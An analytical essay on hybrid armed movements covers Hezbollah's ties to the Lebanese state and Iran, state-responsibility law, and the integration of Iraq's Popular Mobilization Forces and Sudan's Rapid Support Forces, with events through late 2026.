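Security Council Resolution 1701 ended the fighting that August. It called on Hezbollah to stop all attacks and Israel to stop all offensive operations. Between the Blue Line and the Litani river, only the Lebanese state and UNIFIL, the UN force in the south, were allowed to have armed personnel and weapons. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, told his cabinet that Hezbollah would no longer be a state within a state and that Israel would deal with the Lebanese government instead, as Sofer reported in *Olmert*.

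Hezbollah evaded an obligation under the resolution that it had accepted as a party in government. Calculli points out that Lebanon could not have accepted the resolution without at least the tacit consent of Hezbollah, which was in the cabinet. Hezbollah did not openly defy the resolution afterwards. It moved most of its weapons to the Bekaa valley, outside UNIFIL's area, but secretly kept a fighting capability in the south. In an early report, reproduced in Al-Bab's *Implementation of SCR 1701*, the UN Secretary-General was encouraged by the deployment of Lebanese soldiers and UN troops south of the Litani. Later UN reports repeatedly acknowledged a lack of progress on disarmament. *Hizballah's Deep State in Lebanon*, a paper from the Israeli think tank JISS, cites senior Israeli officers who said that known Hezbollah members had appeared in southern villages in Lebanese army uniform. These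 officers had an interest in discrediting the army, but Hezbollah's attacks from the south after October 2023 left little doubt that it had kept a force there.

### Syria and the policy of dissociation

When Syria's uprising became a civil war, Lebanon's official policy was "dissociation", which meant staying out of the war. Najib Mikati's cabinet followed this policy even though Hezbollah and its allies held a majority of its seats. On 11 June 2012, Lebanese leaders also agreed on the Baabda Declaration. UN News reported that Hezbollah's bloc took part. Two of its main opponents, Saad Hariri and Samir Geagea, were absent.

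The full text of the declaration is in Ziade's *Identical letters dated 13 June 2012* (2012), which Lebanon's mission sent to the UN. It says that Lebanon should avoid regional and international conflicts, and that nobody may use the country as a "base, corridor or starting point" to smuggle weapons and fighters. It makes exceptions to neutrality for internationally recognized resolutions, Arab consensus and the Palestinian cause. None of these exceptions obviously covered a war to keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria.

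Hezbollah's fighters were in Syria by 2012. Nasrallah explicitly acknowledged this on 25 May 2013, during the battle for the border town of Qusair, as Al-Monitor (2013) reported. "It is our battle, and we are up to it," he said, in a speech quoted by the Deccan Herald. He argued that Israel would invade Lebanon if the rebels won. In June President Michel Suleiman said that Hezbollah's involvement should end in Qusair and that its men should return home (DW, *Hezbollah told to leave Syria*, 2013), but they stayed for years.

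Elkayam's *Estimate of Hezbollah's fatalities during the Syrian civil war*, a study for an Israeli intelligence centre, identified 1,139 dead by name from 2011 to 2018 and put the likely total at about 1,250. AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, counted at least 1,233 from January 2012 to October 2018. The two figures are close, but both counts relied on public sources, so they could have missed the same deaths. AGSIW noticed that before Nasrallah's speech, Hezbollah's media reported a suspicious number of young men dying in traffic accidents or of heart failure. By comparison, Hezbollah lost 1,276 fighters in 18 years of guerrilla war against the Israeli occupation, according to an Associated Press report published by Fox News, *A look at senior Lebanese Hezbollah figures killed in Syria*.

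The war in Syria also harmed other Lebanese. By June 2013, fighting between supporters and opponents of Assad had killed dozens of people in Tripoli, although the city had seen such clashes before and Hezbollah was not their only cause. But the International Crisis Group credited Hezbollah's intervention with securing the movement's weapons supply route and creating a buffer zone that largely sealed Lebanon's eastern border against jihadist attacks. The buffer helped many Lebanese who had never wanted Hezbollah in Syria, but they had no chance to weigh it against the risks beforehand.

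### The front of October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. The next day Hezbollah fired on Israeli positions in the Shebaa Farms, and then extended its attacks to villages in northern Israel. Calculli describes these attacks as part of a coordinated regional effort to draw Israeli forces away from Gaza. Lebanon had no president at the time and only a caretaker cabinet, again under Mikati. He said later that month that he was trying to keep the country out of the war. His cabinet had not authorized Hezbollah's attacks and had no means of stopping them.

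The Baabda Declaration gave Hezbollah a better excuse for these attacks than for fighting in Syria, because it exempts the Palestinian cause from neutrality. But it does not allow one party to decide on war for everyone else, and it calls for respect for Resolution 1701, which the attacks violated.

About 60,000 Israelis left their homes near the border, as did close to 100,000 Lebanese before Israel escalated the war in September 2024. Lebanon's health ministry counted just over 4,000 dead, but a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) puts the losses among Hezbollah's fighters alone at about 5,000, so at least one figure must be incomplete or wrong. The ministry may well have missed fighters whose bodies never reached a hospital.

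### Iran's orders and Hezbollah's choices

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a movement is free to disobey its patron, because they seldom know what the patron ordered and the movement may never use that freedom.

A good deal of evidence suggests that Hezbollah follows Iran. JISS quotes Amal Saad-Ghorayeb, a writer sympathetic to Hezbollah, as saying that the rule of the supreme jurist, the doctrine that gives Iran's leader his authority, has been part of the movement's thought since its foundation. Crisis Group text reposted by the Lebanese site Daleel Madani says that Hezbollah could not change course in Syria without Iran's agreement. Hezbollah attacked Israel on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, even though the group was still weak from the previous war.

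These events also fit an account in which Hezbollah acts for its own reasons. International Crisis Group's *Hizbollah's Syria Conundrum* (2017) concludes that Hezbollah went into Syria primarily to save itself, which is plausible because its weapons came through Syria. Hezbollah officials told Reuters that they had expected the 2026 war to force Lebanon onto the agenda of talks between Washington and Tehran, and hoped that Iranian pressure would then secure a firmer ceasefire than the one of November 2024. Officials accused of fighting for Iran have good reason to claim a Lebanese motive, but this one is at least specific. Hezbollah also stayed out when Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025.

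AGSI, a Washington institute, concludes that Hezbollah was fighting independently in Syria because its losses peaked at a different time from those of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But according to the same article, Iran preferred to save Assad through Hezbollah and sent other fighters when Hezbollah's losses became too heavy, so a single Iranian plan could have produced the separate peaks. AGSI also notes that there was no sign of Iranian officers commanding Hezbollah's troops. This is better evidence of independence, though it bears more on command in the field than on the decision to go to war.

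The Israeli centre that published Elkayam's count sorted the dead by the purpose of the fighting and found that 43 percent had died for goals unconnected with Lebanese interests and 14 percent for purely Iranian ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Some 14 percent of Hezbollah KIA in Syria died for purely Iranian goals*. Even if the sorting is right, it shows who benefited from the fighting, not who decided on it, because Hezbollah could have chosen to serve Iran's aims, and Iran could have ordered it to do something it already wanted to do.

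A better test would be a case in which the patron and the movement are known to have wanted different things, as Iran and Hamas did over Syria. Hamas also depended on Iranian money, but its leaders left Damascus in 2012 and sided with the Syrian uprising, and Iran cut their funding. Hezbollah has no comparable break on record. June 2025 would count as one if Iran asked for help and Hezbollah refused, but Iran may not have asked, and Hezbollah may have been too weak to fight. The available evidence fits a movement that runs its own operations and shares its patron's main aims. It is still unclear whether Hezbollah could refuse Iran something that Iran considered vital.

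### What a state must answer for in law

Under international law, a state is responsible for its own conduct but generally not for what private people do on its territory. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Five of them might be grounds for attributing Hezbollah's 2006 raid to Lebanon.

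| Article | The state answers if | The 2006 raid and Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of its organs did the act | No. Hezbollah's fighters belonged to no state body |
| 5 | Its law gave the group governmental authority | Weak. A ministerial statement is not a statute |
| 8 | It instructed, directed or controlled the group | No |
| 9 | The group did the state's work where officials were absent and the situation called for it | Arguable for policing the south, but not for a raid abroad |
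| 11 | It acknowledged and adopted the act as its own | No. The cabinet disowned the raid |

Hezbollah's seats in cabinet do not by themselves make Lebanon responsible for the raid. A minister acting as a minister is an organ of the state, but a military commander does not become a state organ because a party colleague runs a ministry. The answer would change if a Hezbollah minister had used his office to help prepare the raid.

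The rule on control has caused the most argument. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and armed against Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support was not enough to make the United States responsible, which would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

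In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Whether the war in Bosnia was international depended on Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. The chamber held that "overall control" was enough for an organized armed group. A state has such control if it finances or equips the group and helps plan its military activity in general, even if it does not order each operation. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

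Lebanon had neither kind of control over Hezbollah. Iran comes much closer, since its money, weapons and close coordination with Hezbollah in Syria might well amount to overall control. Effective control, the International Court's test, would require evidence that Iran directed a particular operation, and such evidence is seldom public. Under that test, an attack like the one in 2006 might be legally attributable to neither Lebanon nor Iran.

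Lebanon still has its own duties. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. When the UN Human Rights Council discussed the Commission's report, Israel's delegate complained that it ignored Lebanon's obligations to disarm Hezbollah and prevent attacks from its soil. The report did have this gap, but the Council had limited the Commission's mandate to Israel's conduct in Lebanon. How far Lebanon failed in these duties depends on what it could have done. Its army could hardly have disarmed Hezbollah by force in 2006, but weakness alone could not excuse its governments, because they had also endorsed the resistance for years.

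The Commission found that Lebanon was a party to the war, even though its army took no active part in the fighting. It pointed to Hezbollah's place in parliament and government, and it cited a government policy statement and a speech by the president as evidence of an "inferred link" between the state and the resistance. It also noted that Israel had blockaded Lebanon and bombed army barracks and radar stations. The Israeli attacks are the strongest of these grounds, because one state's use of force against another is enough to make a conflict international. But that only determines which rules of war apply. A country can become a party to a war by being attacked, so the finding does not make the raid Lebanon's act.

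### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Israel took a simpler position in 2006 and called the raid the act of a sovereign state, Lebanon. A government that cannot prove such a claim may rely on a disputed reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The article does not specify who the attacker must be. The United States and some of its allies conclude that a state that has been attacked may strike an armed group in another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attacks. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent.

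Opponents reply that the doctrine lets powerful states decide when weaker ones have lost the protection of their borders. Relatively few governments have endorsed it in general terms, and the International Court of Justice has not accepted it. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the court did not decide whether a state may use force in self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

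The doctrine is especially awkward when the armed group is part of the government, because the group then helps decide whether the government is willing to stop it. In 2006 Lebanon was mostly unable to stop Hezbollah. From July 2008 Hezbollah and its allies had a blocking third in the cabinet, so they could also make it unwilling to. An outside state might reasonably argue that this strengthens its case for acting against Hezbollah, but it would not by itself make the ministers Hezbollah outmanoeuvred, or the army they nominally command, lawful targets.

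Even supporters of the doctrine accept that the force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat from the group. In July 2006 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, recognized Israel's right to defend itself and condemned its excessive use of force. The Commission called Hezbollah's raid illegal, but found that Israel's response had quickly grown into an attack on the whole of Lebanon.

### One movement, two wings

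Foreign governments and Hezbollah have dealt with each other directly for decades. According to Calculli, Nasrallah appointed a liaison officer to UNIFIL in the 1990s. In 1996 the United States brokered an understanding between Israel and Lebanon not to target civilians. Iran and Syria helped to negotiate it, and Hezbollah supported it. In 2002 President Jacques Chirac of France invited Nasrallah to a summit of French-speaking countries in Beirut. Two years later France co-sponsored the resolution calling for Hezbollah's disarmament.

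The European Union tried to keep diplomatic contact with Hezbollah while punishing its violence. In July 2012 a bomb killed five Israeli tourists and their Bulgarian driver in Burgas, and Bulgaria blamed Hezbollah. A year later EU governments put Hezbollah's "military wing" on their terrorist list, but not its political party. European diplomats could therefore still meet Hezbollah's ministers and send aid to Lebanon's government.

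The distinction between military and political wings describes Hezbollah poorly. Naim Qassem, then its deputy leader, said in 2012 that it had no such separate wings. Freezing only the military wing's assets is also unlikely to catch much money if both wings are under one leadership. The listing makes more sense as a diplomatic compromise, since every member state had to agree to it and some had peacekeepers in southern Lebanon.

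Other states ban the whole movement. The United States listed it in 1997, Canada in 2002 and the Netherlands in 2004. Britain, which had banned only parts of Hezbollah, extended the ban to all of it in 2019, and Germany prohibited its activities in 2020. A full ban reflects how Hezbollah is led, but it does not settle how governments should deal with Lebanese institutions where Hezbollah has influence. According to JISS, the United States gave the Lebanese army $1.7 billion between 2006 and 2019, and the European Union was a major supporter of General Security, whose director JISS considers close to Hezbollah.

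Gaston (2021), in *Practical Challenges and Hybrid Hypocrisy*, traces the difficulty to laws on aid, partnership and sanctions, which are often written for either states or nonstate groups, so a hybrid actor fits neither category. But she doubts that legal status decides how Western governments behave. The United States has supported several armed groups outside regular state forces in Iraq and Syria, and she thinks it shuns Hezbollah mainly because of Iran. Hezbollah's case supports her view, since France and the United States chose opposite policies toward the same movement with the same seats in parliament.

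### Israel's debate about Lebanon

Israelis have argued since the 2006 war about whether to fight Hezbollah alone or Lebanon as a whole. During the war, Udi Adam, the head of Israel's Northern Command, said the conflict was between Israel and the Lebanese state and that everything inside Lebanon was a legitimate target. Giora Eiland, a former national security adviser, later argued that Israel's mistake had been to fight Hezbollah instead of the state. After Hezbollah and its allies did well in the 2018 election, the minister Naftali Bennett said Israel would not differentiate between Hezbollah and Lebanon.

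The reasoning behind this view, according to JISS, is that if Hezbollah has taken over the state, sparing the state in a war lets the movement hide behind institutions it controls, and Western aid to those institutions helps Hezbollah. Many Lebanese reply that elections still work, that real opposition parties exist, and that some security bodies do not answer to Hezbollah. JISS itself takes a middle position, calling Hezbollah a "deep state" that dominates the key decisions but lets other institutions function.

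The case for attacking the Lebanese state usually assumes that enough damage would make Lebanon's leaders restrain Hezbollah. But JISS also argues that nobody can use the army, the courts or the cabinet against Hezbollah's wishes, which would mean the leaders could not restrain it however much damage they suffered. If JISS is wrong about this, destroying these institutions would weaken the people most likely to try to restrain Hezbollah. JISS's claim looks weaker now than in 2019. In April 2026 Lebanon's government held its first face-to-face talks with Israel in decades, although Hezbollah firmly opposed them, as reported in Arab News' *Hezbollah pays steep price in battle to reverse its fortunes*.

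### The maritime agreement of 2022

The government and Hezbollah did not always work against each other abroad. Lebanon and Israel, which have no diplomatic relations, both claimed about 860 square kilometres of sea that might contain gas. American mediators had worked on the dispute for a decade. In 2020 Lebanese negotiators made a larger claim that reached into Karish, a gas field Israel was preparing to exploit, but Lebanon never formally registered the larger claim with the UN.

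A production ship arrived at Karish in June 2022. On 2 July Hezbollah sent three unarmed drones towards the field, and Israel shot them down. Mikati's government called the launch unacceptable and said it had taken place outside the state's responsibility. Nasrallah then threatened war if Israel extracted gas before Lebanon obtained its rights. The American envoy, Amos Hochstein, continued to negotiate with Lebanon's president, prime minister and speaker. The two countries completed the agreement on 27 October by sending separate letters to the United States.

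Lebanon received nearly all of the 860 square kilometres and the right to explore the Qana prospect, which extends into Israeli waters. The French company TotalEnergies, which held the licence, was to compensate Israel for its share of any gas there. Israel kept all of Karish. Nasrallah declared Hezbollah's mobilization over.

He also claimed that Hezbollah's threats had produced the result. Benjamin Netanyahu, then in opposition, agreed that the threats had worked and called the deal a surrender. They probably made Israel more eager to settle before production began, and Israeli officials defended the agreement partly as a way to avoid a war. But a 2012 American proposal had already offered Lebanon more than half of the disputed area, so the threats can explain only part of what it gained. Lebanon also gave up its larger claim. Europe's demand for gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave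 Washington and Israel other reasons to hurry.

Hezbollah could not have obtained the deal alone, because Israel would not have signed a border agreement with it and no energy company could have drilled under its licence. Lebanon's negotiators could disown the drones and still benefit from Israel's fear of more. This worked while Hezbollah wanted the same outcome as the government and was willing to stop once they achieved it. A year later, TotalEnergies finished its first well at Qana without finding commercial quantities of gas, and by then Hezbollah had opened the new front on land.

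## Armed movements on the state payroll in Iraq and Sudan

Lebanese cabinets endorsed Hezbollah's weapons but never made its fighters part of the armed forces. Iraq and Sudan did incorporate armed movements into theirs. In November 2016, Iraq's parliament made the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) part of the armed forces, under the prime minister. Two months later, Sudan's parliament passed a similar law placing the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under the president. In November 2026, Iraq's prime minister still had to bargain with PMF leaders before his troops could enter a farming district near Baghdad. The RSF has been at war with Sudan's army since April 2023.

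### From a cleric's call to a statute

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and the army collapsed across much of the north. On 13 June a representative of Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, called on men who could fight to volunteer. Sistani wanted them to join the state's forces, but the army could not absorb tens of thousands of recruits, and most joined Shia militias that already had commanders, camps and often Iranian advisers. The government set up a commission to administer these groups as the PMF. The strongest were the Badr Organization, Asaib Ahl al-Haq and Kata'ib Hezbollah, the militia discussed earlier as a possible proxy of Iran.

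Iraq's constitution forbids militias outside the armed forces, so the mobilization was probably unconstitutional at first, as Gaston points out. The law of November 2016 addressed this by describing the PMF as an independent military formation within the armed forces, attached to the commander-in-chief, who is the prime minister. The short law made members subject to military law and required them to cut their ties with political parties, but it left the brigades as they were. A man who had joined Kata'ib Hezbollah in 2014 could stay in the same unit under the same commander and draw a state salary.

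The law also suited the United States in one respect, since it had been arming Sunni tribal fighters against Islamic State and had tried to get them into a new Iraqi National Guard. When the National Guard plan failed, according to Gaston, the United States accepted their inclusion in the PMF.

### Payroll and parliament

The PMF had roughly 110,000 people on its payroll in 2016 and about 122,000 a few years later. The three-year budget that parliament passed in 2023 provided for about 238,000, at a cost of around $3 billion a year. The number of actual fighters may be a good deal lower, because Iraqi commanders have a long history of drawing pay for soldiers who don't exist. The war against Islamic State cannot explain why the payroll almost doubled, because the group had lost its last Iraqi towns in 2017. Patronage seems a more likely reason, because parties with brigades in the PMF had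 brought the government then in office to power.

The law bans political ties, but the factions get around this by running for parliament under separate names. An alliance led by Badr's Hadi al-Amiri won 48 of the 329 seats in 2018 but only 17 in 2021. In the November 2025 election, Asaib Ahl al-Haq's list won about 27 seats and Badr's about 20, while Kata'ib Hezbollah's list went from one seat to six. Cambanis and Mansour observe that Iraq's main armed groups have representatives in the executive, the legislature and the judiciary.

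The election made any prime minister who wanted to disarm these groups more dependent on their votes. Ali al-Zaidi took office in May 2026 through a settlement within the Coordination Framework, the ruling alliance of Shia parties, according to Mandi's *Iraq Pushes To Reassert Control Over Jurf al-Sakhar*. He had American backing and promised to disarm the militias. Yet on 15 October parliament approved Laith al-Khazali, a senior leader of Asaib Ahl al-Haq, as one of his three deputies. The United States lists Asaib Ahl al-Haq as a terrorist organization and has imposed sanctions on Khazali personally, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq's official security convoys*.

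### Why some brigades take orders elsewhere

Taqi (2026), in *Who Holds the Keys to Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces?*, describes the PMF as an umbrella over brigades whose factions keep varying degrees of independence and disagree sharply about Iran and which clerics to follow. In 2020, for example, four brigades loyal to Sistani left the PMF commission's control and moved directly under the prime minister. They had joined under the same law and drawn the same pay as Kata'ib Hezbollah's brigades. The clerics they followed wanted them under the state, so the law did not have to change their loyalty.

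The brigades closest to Iran joined as complete units and kept their leaders. People from the same factions also gained control of the PMF's command. Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, a founder of Kata'ib Hezbollah, ran the PMF in practice until an American drone strike killed him in January 2020. The current chief of staff, Abdul Aziz al-Mohammadawi, known as Abu Fadak, comes from the same group. The prime minister's orders therefore reach these brigades through commanders who may be loyal first to their faction.

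In May 2021, when Mustafa al-Kadhimi was prime minister, security forces arrested Qasim Muslih, the commander of the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) in western Anbar province, in connection with the killing of an activist. PMF fighters surrounded government sites in central Baghdad. A judge released Muslih two weeks later, citing a lack of evidence. The evidence may have been weak, but the fighters acted before the judge had ruled on it.

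Because the PMF is also officially an organ of the state, Iraq is answerable for more than Lebanon was in 2006, including official acts that exceed or violate orders. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, groups allied with Tehran claimed hundreds of attacks on American interests in Iraq and the region, including in Gulf states, according to *Iraqi forces enter Iran-backed Kataeb Hezbollah stronghold*, an AFP report in Yeni Şafak. Such groups often claim attacks under the name "Islamic Resistance in Iraq" instead of their PMF brigade numbers. This lets the government say that the PMF was not involved, as Lebanese governments could say of Hezbollah, but it has not protected the PMF from retaliation. A photograph in Al-Monitor's *Renewed Iraq attacks test Zaidi’s push to disarm Iran-backed militias* (2026) shows mourners in Baghdad with the bodies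 of PMF members killed in American and Saudi strikes in July 2026.

### The bill that came back

In 2025 the government of Zaidi's predecessor, Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, sent parliament a bill to replace the short law of 2016. The bill would have given the PMF a full organizational structure and a military academy, and would have given its chairman the rank of minister. Parliament gave the bill its second reading in July. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, told Sudani that month that it would entrench Iranian influence and armed terrorist groups. The government withdrew the bill in August, before a final vote.

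The idea returned a year later. In *Iraq PMF law risks entrenching Iran-backed militias as parallel force*, Aldroubi (2026) warned in August that new legislation could cement the militias' power and complicate American demands for disarmament. Aldroubi also reported that Zaidi's government approved a bill by the end of September, and that critics feared it would further legitimize the PMF as a permanent security institution.

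Supporters of a fuller law can fairly argue that a prime minister cannot discipline the PMF unless a statute defines its structure. Such a law would also make it harder for a later prime minister to dissolve the PMF. Whether the state gains from the law depends largely on who appoints and dismisses brigade commanders, because if the factions keep that power, the law mostly protects them.

### What counts as handing weapons to the state

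Zaidi first promised to disarm the militias by 30 September 2026, the date set for the last American troops to leave Iraq. In July government forces tried to seize weapons from one Iran-backed faction and met resistance. After the factions rejected the September deadline, Zaidi moved to a negotiated plan, which he described to the New York Times. According to Ynet's *Iraq PM gives Iran-backed militias until June 2027 to disarm and disband* (2026), the plan begins with a 90-day truce, in which the militias stop their attacks and receive assurances that American forces will not target them. They must then hand over their weapons by 30 June 2027. Their fighters may join the PMF as individuals, and any group that still operates under its own name after the deadline will be outlawed. The militias asked for six more months, while Kata'ib Hezbollah and another hard-line group, Harakat al-Nujaba,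 refused to give up their arms while any foreign troops, including Turkish ones, remained in the country.

An obvious weakness of the plan is that many of these militias already belong to the PMF. Saad Maan, who heads the government's security media office, said in August that the PMF was part of the armed forces and that the order to surrender weapons applied to other groups. Hürriyet Daily News ran the headline *Iraq says arms of mobilization forces will not be collected*. Sources close to the government told Taqi that the factions would deliver their weapons only to the PMF's commission, an arrangement based on a proposal from the speaker of Iran's parliament. The government had not announced such a deal, but the prime minister's military spokesman confirmed that the weapons would go to the PMF and argued that this was legitimate because the PMF is a state institution.

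He is right in law, but in practice Kata'ib Hezbollah could surrender its rockets to a body whose chief of staff comes from the group. On 10 November the government's spokesman said that five groups had accepted state control of their weapons and that talks with two others continued, according to Iran's Young Journalists Club. The spokesman did not name the groups or publish the terms, so it is hard to know how much they conceded.

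### The standoff at Jurf al-Sakhar

In Jurf al-Sakhar, about 60 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, Zaidi had a chance to find out whether the PMF's most independent brigades would obey him. Kata'ib Hezbollah has controlled the district since Islamic State lost it in 2014. Roughly 140,000 former residents remain displaced, according to Mandi, and the area is thought to contain weapons depots and workshops for rockets and drones.

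The dispute began with oil. Shafaq News' *Jurf Al-Sakhr*, an account of the crisis, cites a confidential intelligence report on five years of activity consistent with illegal extraction near the district's pipelines. A member of parliament's security committee estimated that smugglers could take up to 900,000 litres a day, or about 5,700 barrels, which would be worth about $145 million a year at $70 a barrel. That is a large sum for a militia, but the volume is one politician's upper estimate, and nobody has shown how much of the money would reach Kata'ib Hezbollah. The group calls the findings fabricated.

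Zaidi planned a raid but postponed it. Security sources told Alhurra that a senior military commander had leaked the plan to leaders of the PMF and the Coordination Framework (*Leak Forced Iraq’s PM to Call Off Raid on Kataib Hezbollah Stronghold*, 2026). Zaidi then dismissed nine officials, massed troops around the district and gave Kata'ib Hezbollah until the evening of 20 November to hand over security there. A spokesman for the group rejected the demand, saying "not even over our dead bodies", but also called a fight with government forces a "distant dream". Esmail Qaani, the Iranian general who manages relations with these groups, flew in to prevent a clash.

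Government forces entered Jurf al-Nasr on 20 November. *Iraqi security forces deploy in Iran-backed militia stronghold* (Nazeh, Hameed and Abouhassira, 2026) describes the arrangement as an attempt to limit the militia's reach without provoking a confrontation. A new headquarters under the Federal Police took charge of army, police and PMF units. Shafaq News' *PMF confirms cooperation with Iraqi forces in Jurf Al-Nasr* reported that another PMF brigade had replaced Kata'ib Hezbollah's 45th, and quoted a PMF commander as saying that all three of the group's brigades obeyed the prime minister.

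The brigades stood down on 19 November after Abu Hussein al-Hamidawi, Kata'ib Hezbollah's secretary-general, instructed them to, which suggests that they answered to him rather than to the prime minister. In the same statement, he told his fighters to keep upgrading their equipment and training. According to sources in the district, more than 30 percent of the fighters had left by 22 November, and some of their weapons were to go to al-Qaim, on the Syrian border. Most of the fighters remained, sharing positions with government units.

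Michael Pregent, a former American intelligence officer quoted by Mandi, called the operation "cosmetic". *Iraq's government and Kataib Hezbollah agree on middle ground*, an approving article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, similarly described a redeployment that let the group keep its weapons. Pregent probably goes a little too far, because state forces had been unable to enter much of the district for a decade and now have a headquarters there. But the operation gave Zaidi access to territory without giving him command over the brigades.

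Zaidi threatened Kata'ib Hezbollah with soldiers rather than the loss of its salaries, even though Iraq had good reason to save money. War had disrupted its oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz, many public employees went without their July pay, and the government borrowed to cover August's. Cutting off pay to three brigades would probably have required the consent of parties that have brigades of their own. It would also have hurt Kata'ib Hezbollah less than an ordinary army unit, because the group has Iranian support and possibly oil money.

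The United States is still pressing Iraq to do more, and the State Department said on 17 November that it expected Zaidi to hold Iran-aligned militias accountable. Washington has unusual leverage because Iraq's oil revenue passes through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But American pressure also helps the factions, which can present disarmament as a foreign demand made while Iraq is under attack.

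### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed, Arab militias that Sudan's government armed from 2003 to fight rebels in the western region of Darfur. The militias killed and displaced civilians there on a huge scale. In 2013 President Omar al-Bashir reorganized part of them as the RSF, under the intelligence service. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader known as Hemedti, commanded the new force. Bashir wanted it to protect him from his own generals as well as fight rebels, so he had a reason to keep it separate from the army.

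The law of January 2017 made the RSF part of the armed forces but left it autonomous. Dagalo commanded it and answered to the president, Bashir. In April 2019, after months of protests, Dagalo joined the generals who overthrew Bashir. He became deputy to the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, first in a military council and then in the Sovereignty Council, Sudan's collective head of state. In July 2019 Burhan removed the article of the 2017 law that placed the RSF under the army's own legislation. In October 2021 Burhan and Dagalo overthrew the civilian government they had been sharing power with.

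Dagalo had sources of money outside the treasury. In 2017 his forces took control of the gold mines at Jebel Amer in Darfur, and his family's company, Al Junaid, traded gold through the United Arab Emirates. The RSF also earned money by sending fighters to Yemen for the Saudi-led coalition. By 2019 Dagalo claimed to have put more than $1 billion into Sudan's central bank to support the economy. Even if he exaggerated, the government was getting some of its money from a force it would normally fund.

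In December 2022 Burhan, Dagalo and civilian politicians signed a framework for a return to civilian rule, which required the RSF to merge with the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. In the meantime, Dagalo wanted to answer to a civilian head of state, while the army wanted its own chief to command the RSF. The politicians postponed the final signing twice in early April 2023. The RSF moved troops towards an air base at Merowe, in the north, and on 15 April fighting broke out in Khartoum. Each side accuses the other of starting it.

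Burhan formally dissolved the RSF that September, with no effect on the fighting. The RSF and its allies announced their own government on 26 July 2025, and Dagalo took office as head of its presidential council a month later, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (2026). The UN, the African Union and three other organizations trying to mediate met Dagalo's allies in November 2026 but do not recognize that government. Burhan said on 6 October that he would not negotiate with the RSF and that the war would continue until victory, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The war has displaced more than 14 million people, and nearly 20 million face hunger, according to World Food Programme figures cited in The National's *Talks with RSF on transition to civilian rule in Sudan* (2026).

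### The three movements compared

| | Hezbollah | Popular Mobilization Forces | Rapid Support Forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Legal party; cabinets endorsed its arms, but no statute did | Part of the armed forces since 2016 | Part of the armed forces from 2017; dissolved on paper in 2023 |
| Source of pay | Mainly Iran, plus donations and business | Federal budget; some factions have other income | State budget, gold and payments for fighting in Yemen |
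| Chain of command | Its own leaders | The prime minister in law, faction leaders for several brigades | Dagalo, nominally under the head of state until 2023 |
| Outside patron | Iran | Iran, for some factions | By most accounts the United Arab Emirates, which denies it |

The movements differ most in legal status and pay, and least in command. The PMF has a statute and public money for its fighters, while Hezbollah had no statute and little public money. But the leaders of both Kata'ib Hezbollah and Lebanese Hezbollah can decide whether their men stand down. Iran helped build Hezbollah and several of the Iraqi factions, and shares their ideology. The Emirates' link to the RSF seems to rest much more on gold and regional rivalry than on ideology, and Dagalo had already built his force with Sudanese state support.

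### Does integration tame them?

Governments keep trying integration because the alternatives are worse. An attempt to crush a strong militia can start a civil war, and fighters who lose their income may turn to crime or rebellion. In its 2019 report on hybrid actors, the Century Foundation recommended finding ways to incorporate such groups into state institutions and legal frameworks. Official status also gives a government legal authority it can use later. Zaidi addressed the brigades in Jurf al-Sakhar as their commander-in-chief, which no Lebanese prime minister could do with Hezbollah, and the brigades had to at least claim they were obeying him.

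Lebanon's own absorption of civil war militiamen in 1991 was fairly successful. They joined as individual volunteers, after their organizations had agreed to disband as armed forces.

Gaston concludes that neither absorption into the state nor military and political pressure will easily remove groups like the PMF. She notes that even fully legalized groups have kept some forces outside state command, along with their own sources of income. Five years after she wrote it, this describes Kata'ib Hezbollah well. Her argument is less convincing as a general rule, because she looks mostly at groups that survived and does not distinguish between absorbing individual fighters and absorbing whole units.

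Gaston is more persuasive on the problems that integration creates for foreign governments. They are much more reluctant to sanction or kill another state's officials than the leaders of a militia. A law like Iraq's turns militia leaders into state officials without changing what they do. The United States never fully accepted that change for the PMF and kept calling its leaders terrorists, while it supported Sunni tribal forces with a weaker legal position. Washington can reply that the PMF's brigades, unlike the tribal fighters, had attacked its troops. But Gaston points out that Iraq's regular forces have an arguably longer record of alleged abuses, and that foreign governments deal with them anyway because they belong to a recognized state.

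Integration can make the problem worse, as it did in Sudan. The 2017 law gave Dagalo official standing without taking away his command, and his office after 2019 gave him a say in any decision about his own force. By the time anyone set a date for the merger, he had an army that could fight the national one. The timetable itself then became dangerous, because a two-year merger would have removed Dagalo from command while he could still resist, and a ten-year one would have let the RSF keep growing while Burhan waited. Neither man had much reason to trust the other's promises, since whoever gave up his forces first would have had no way to enforce the deal.

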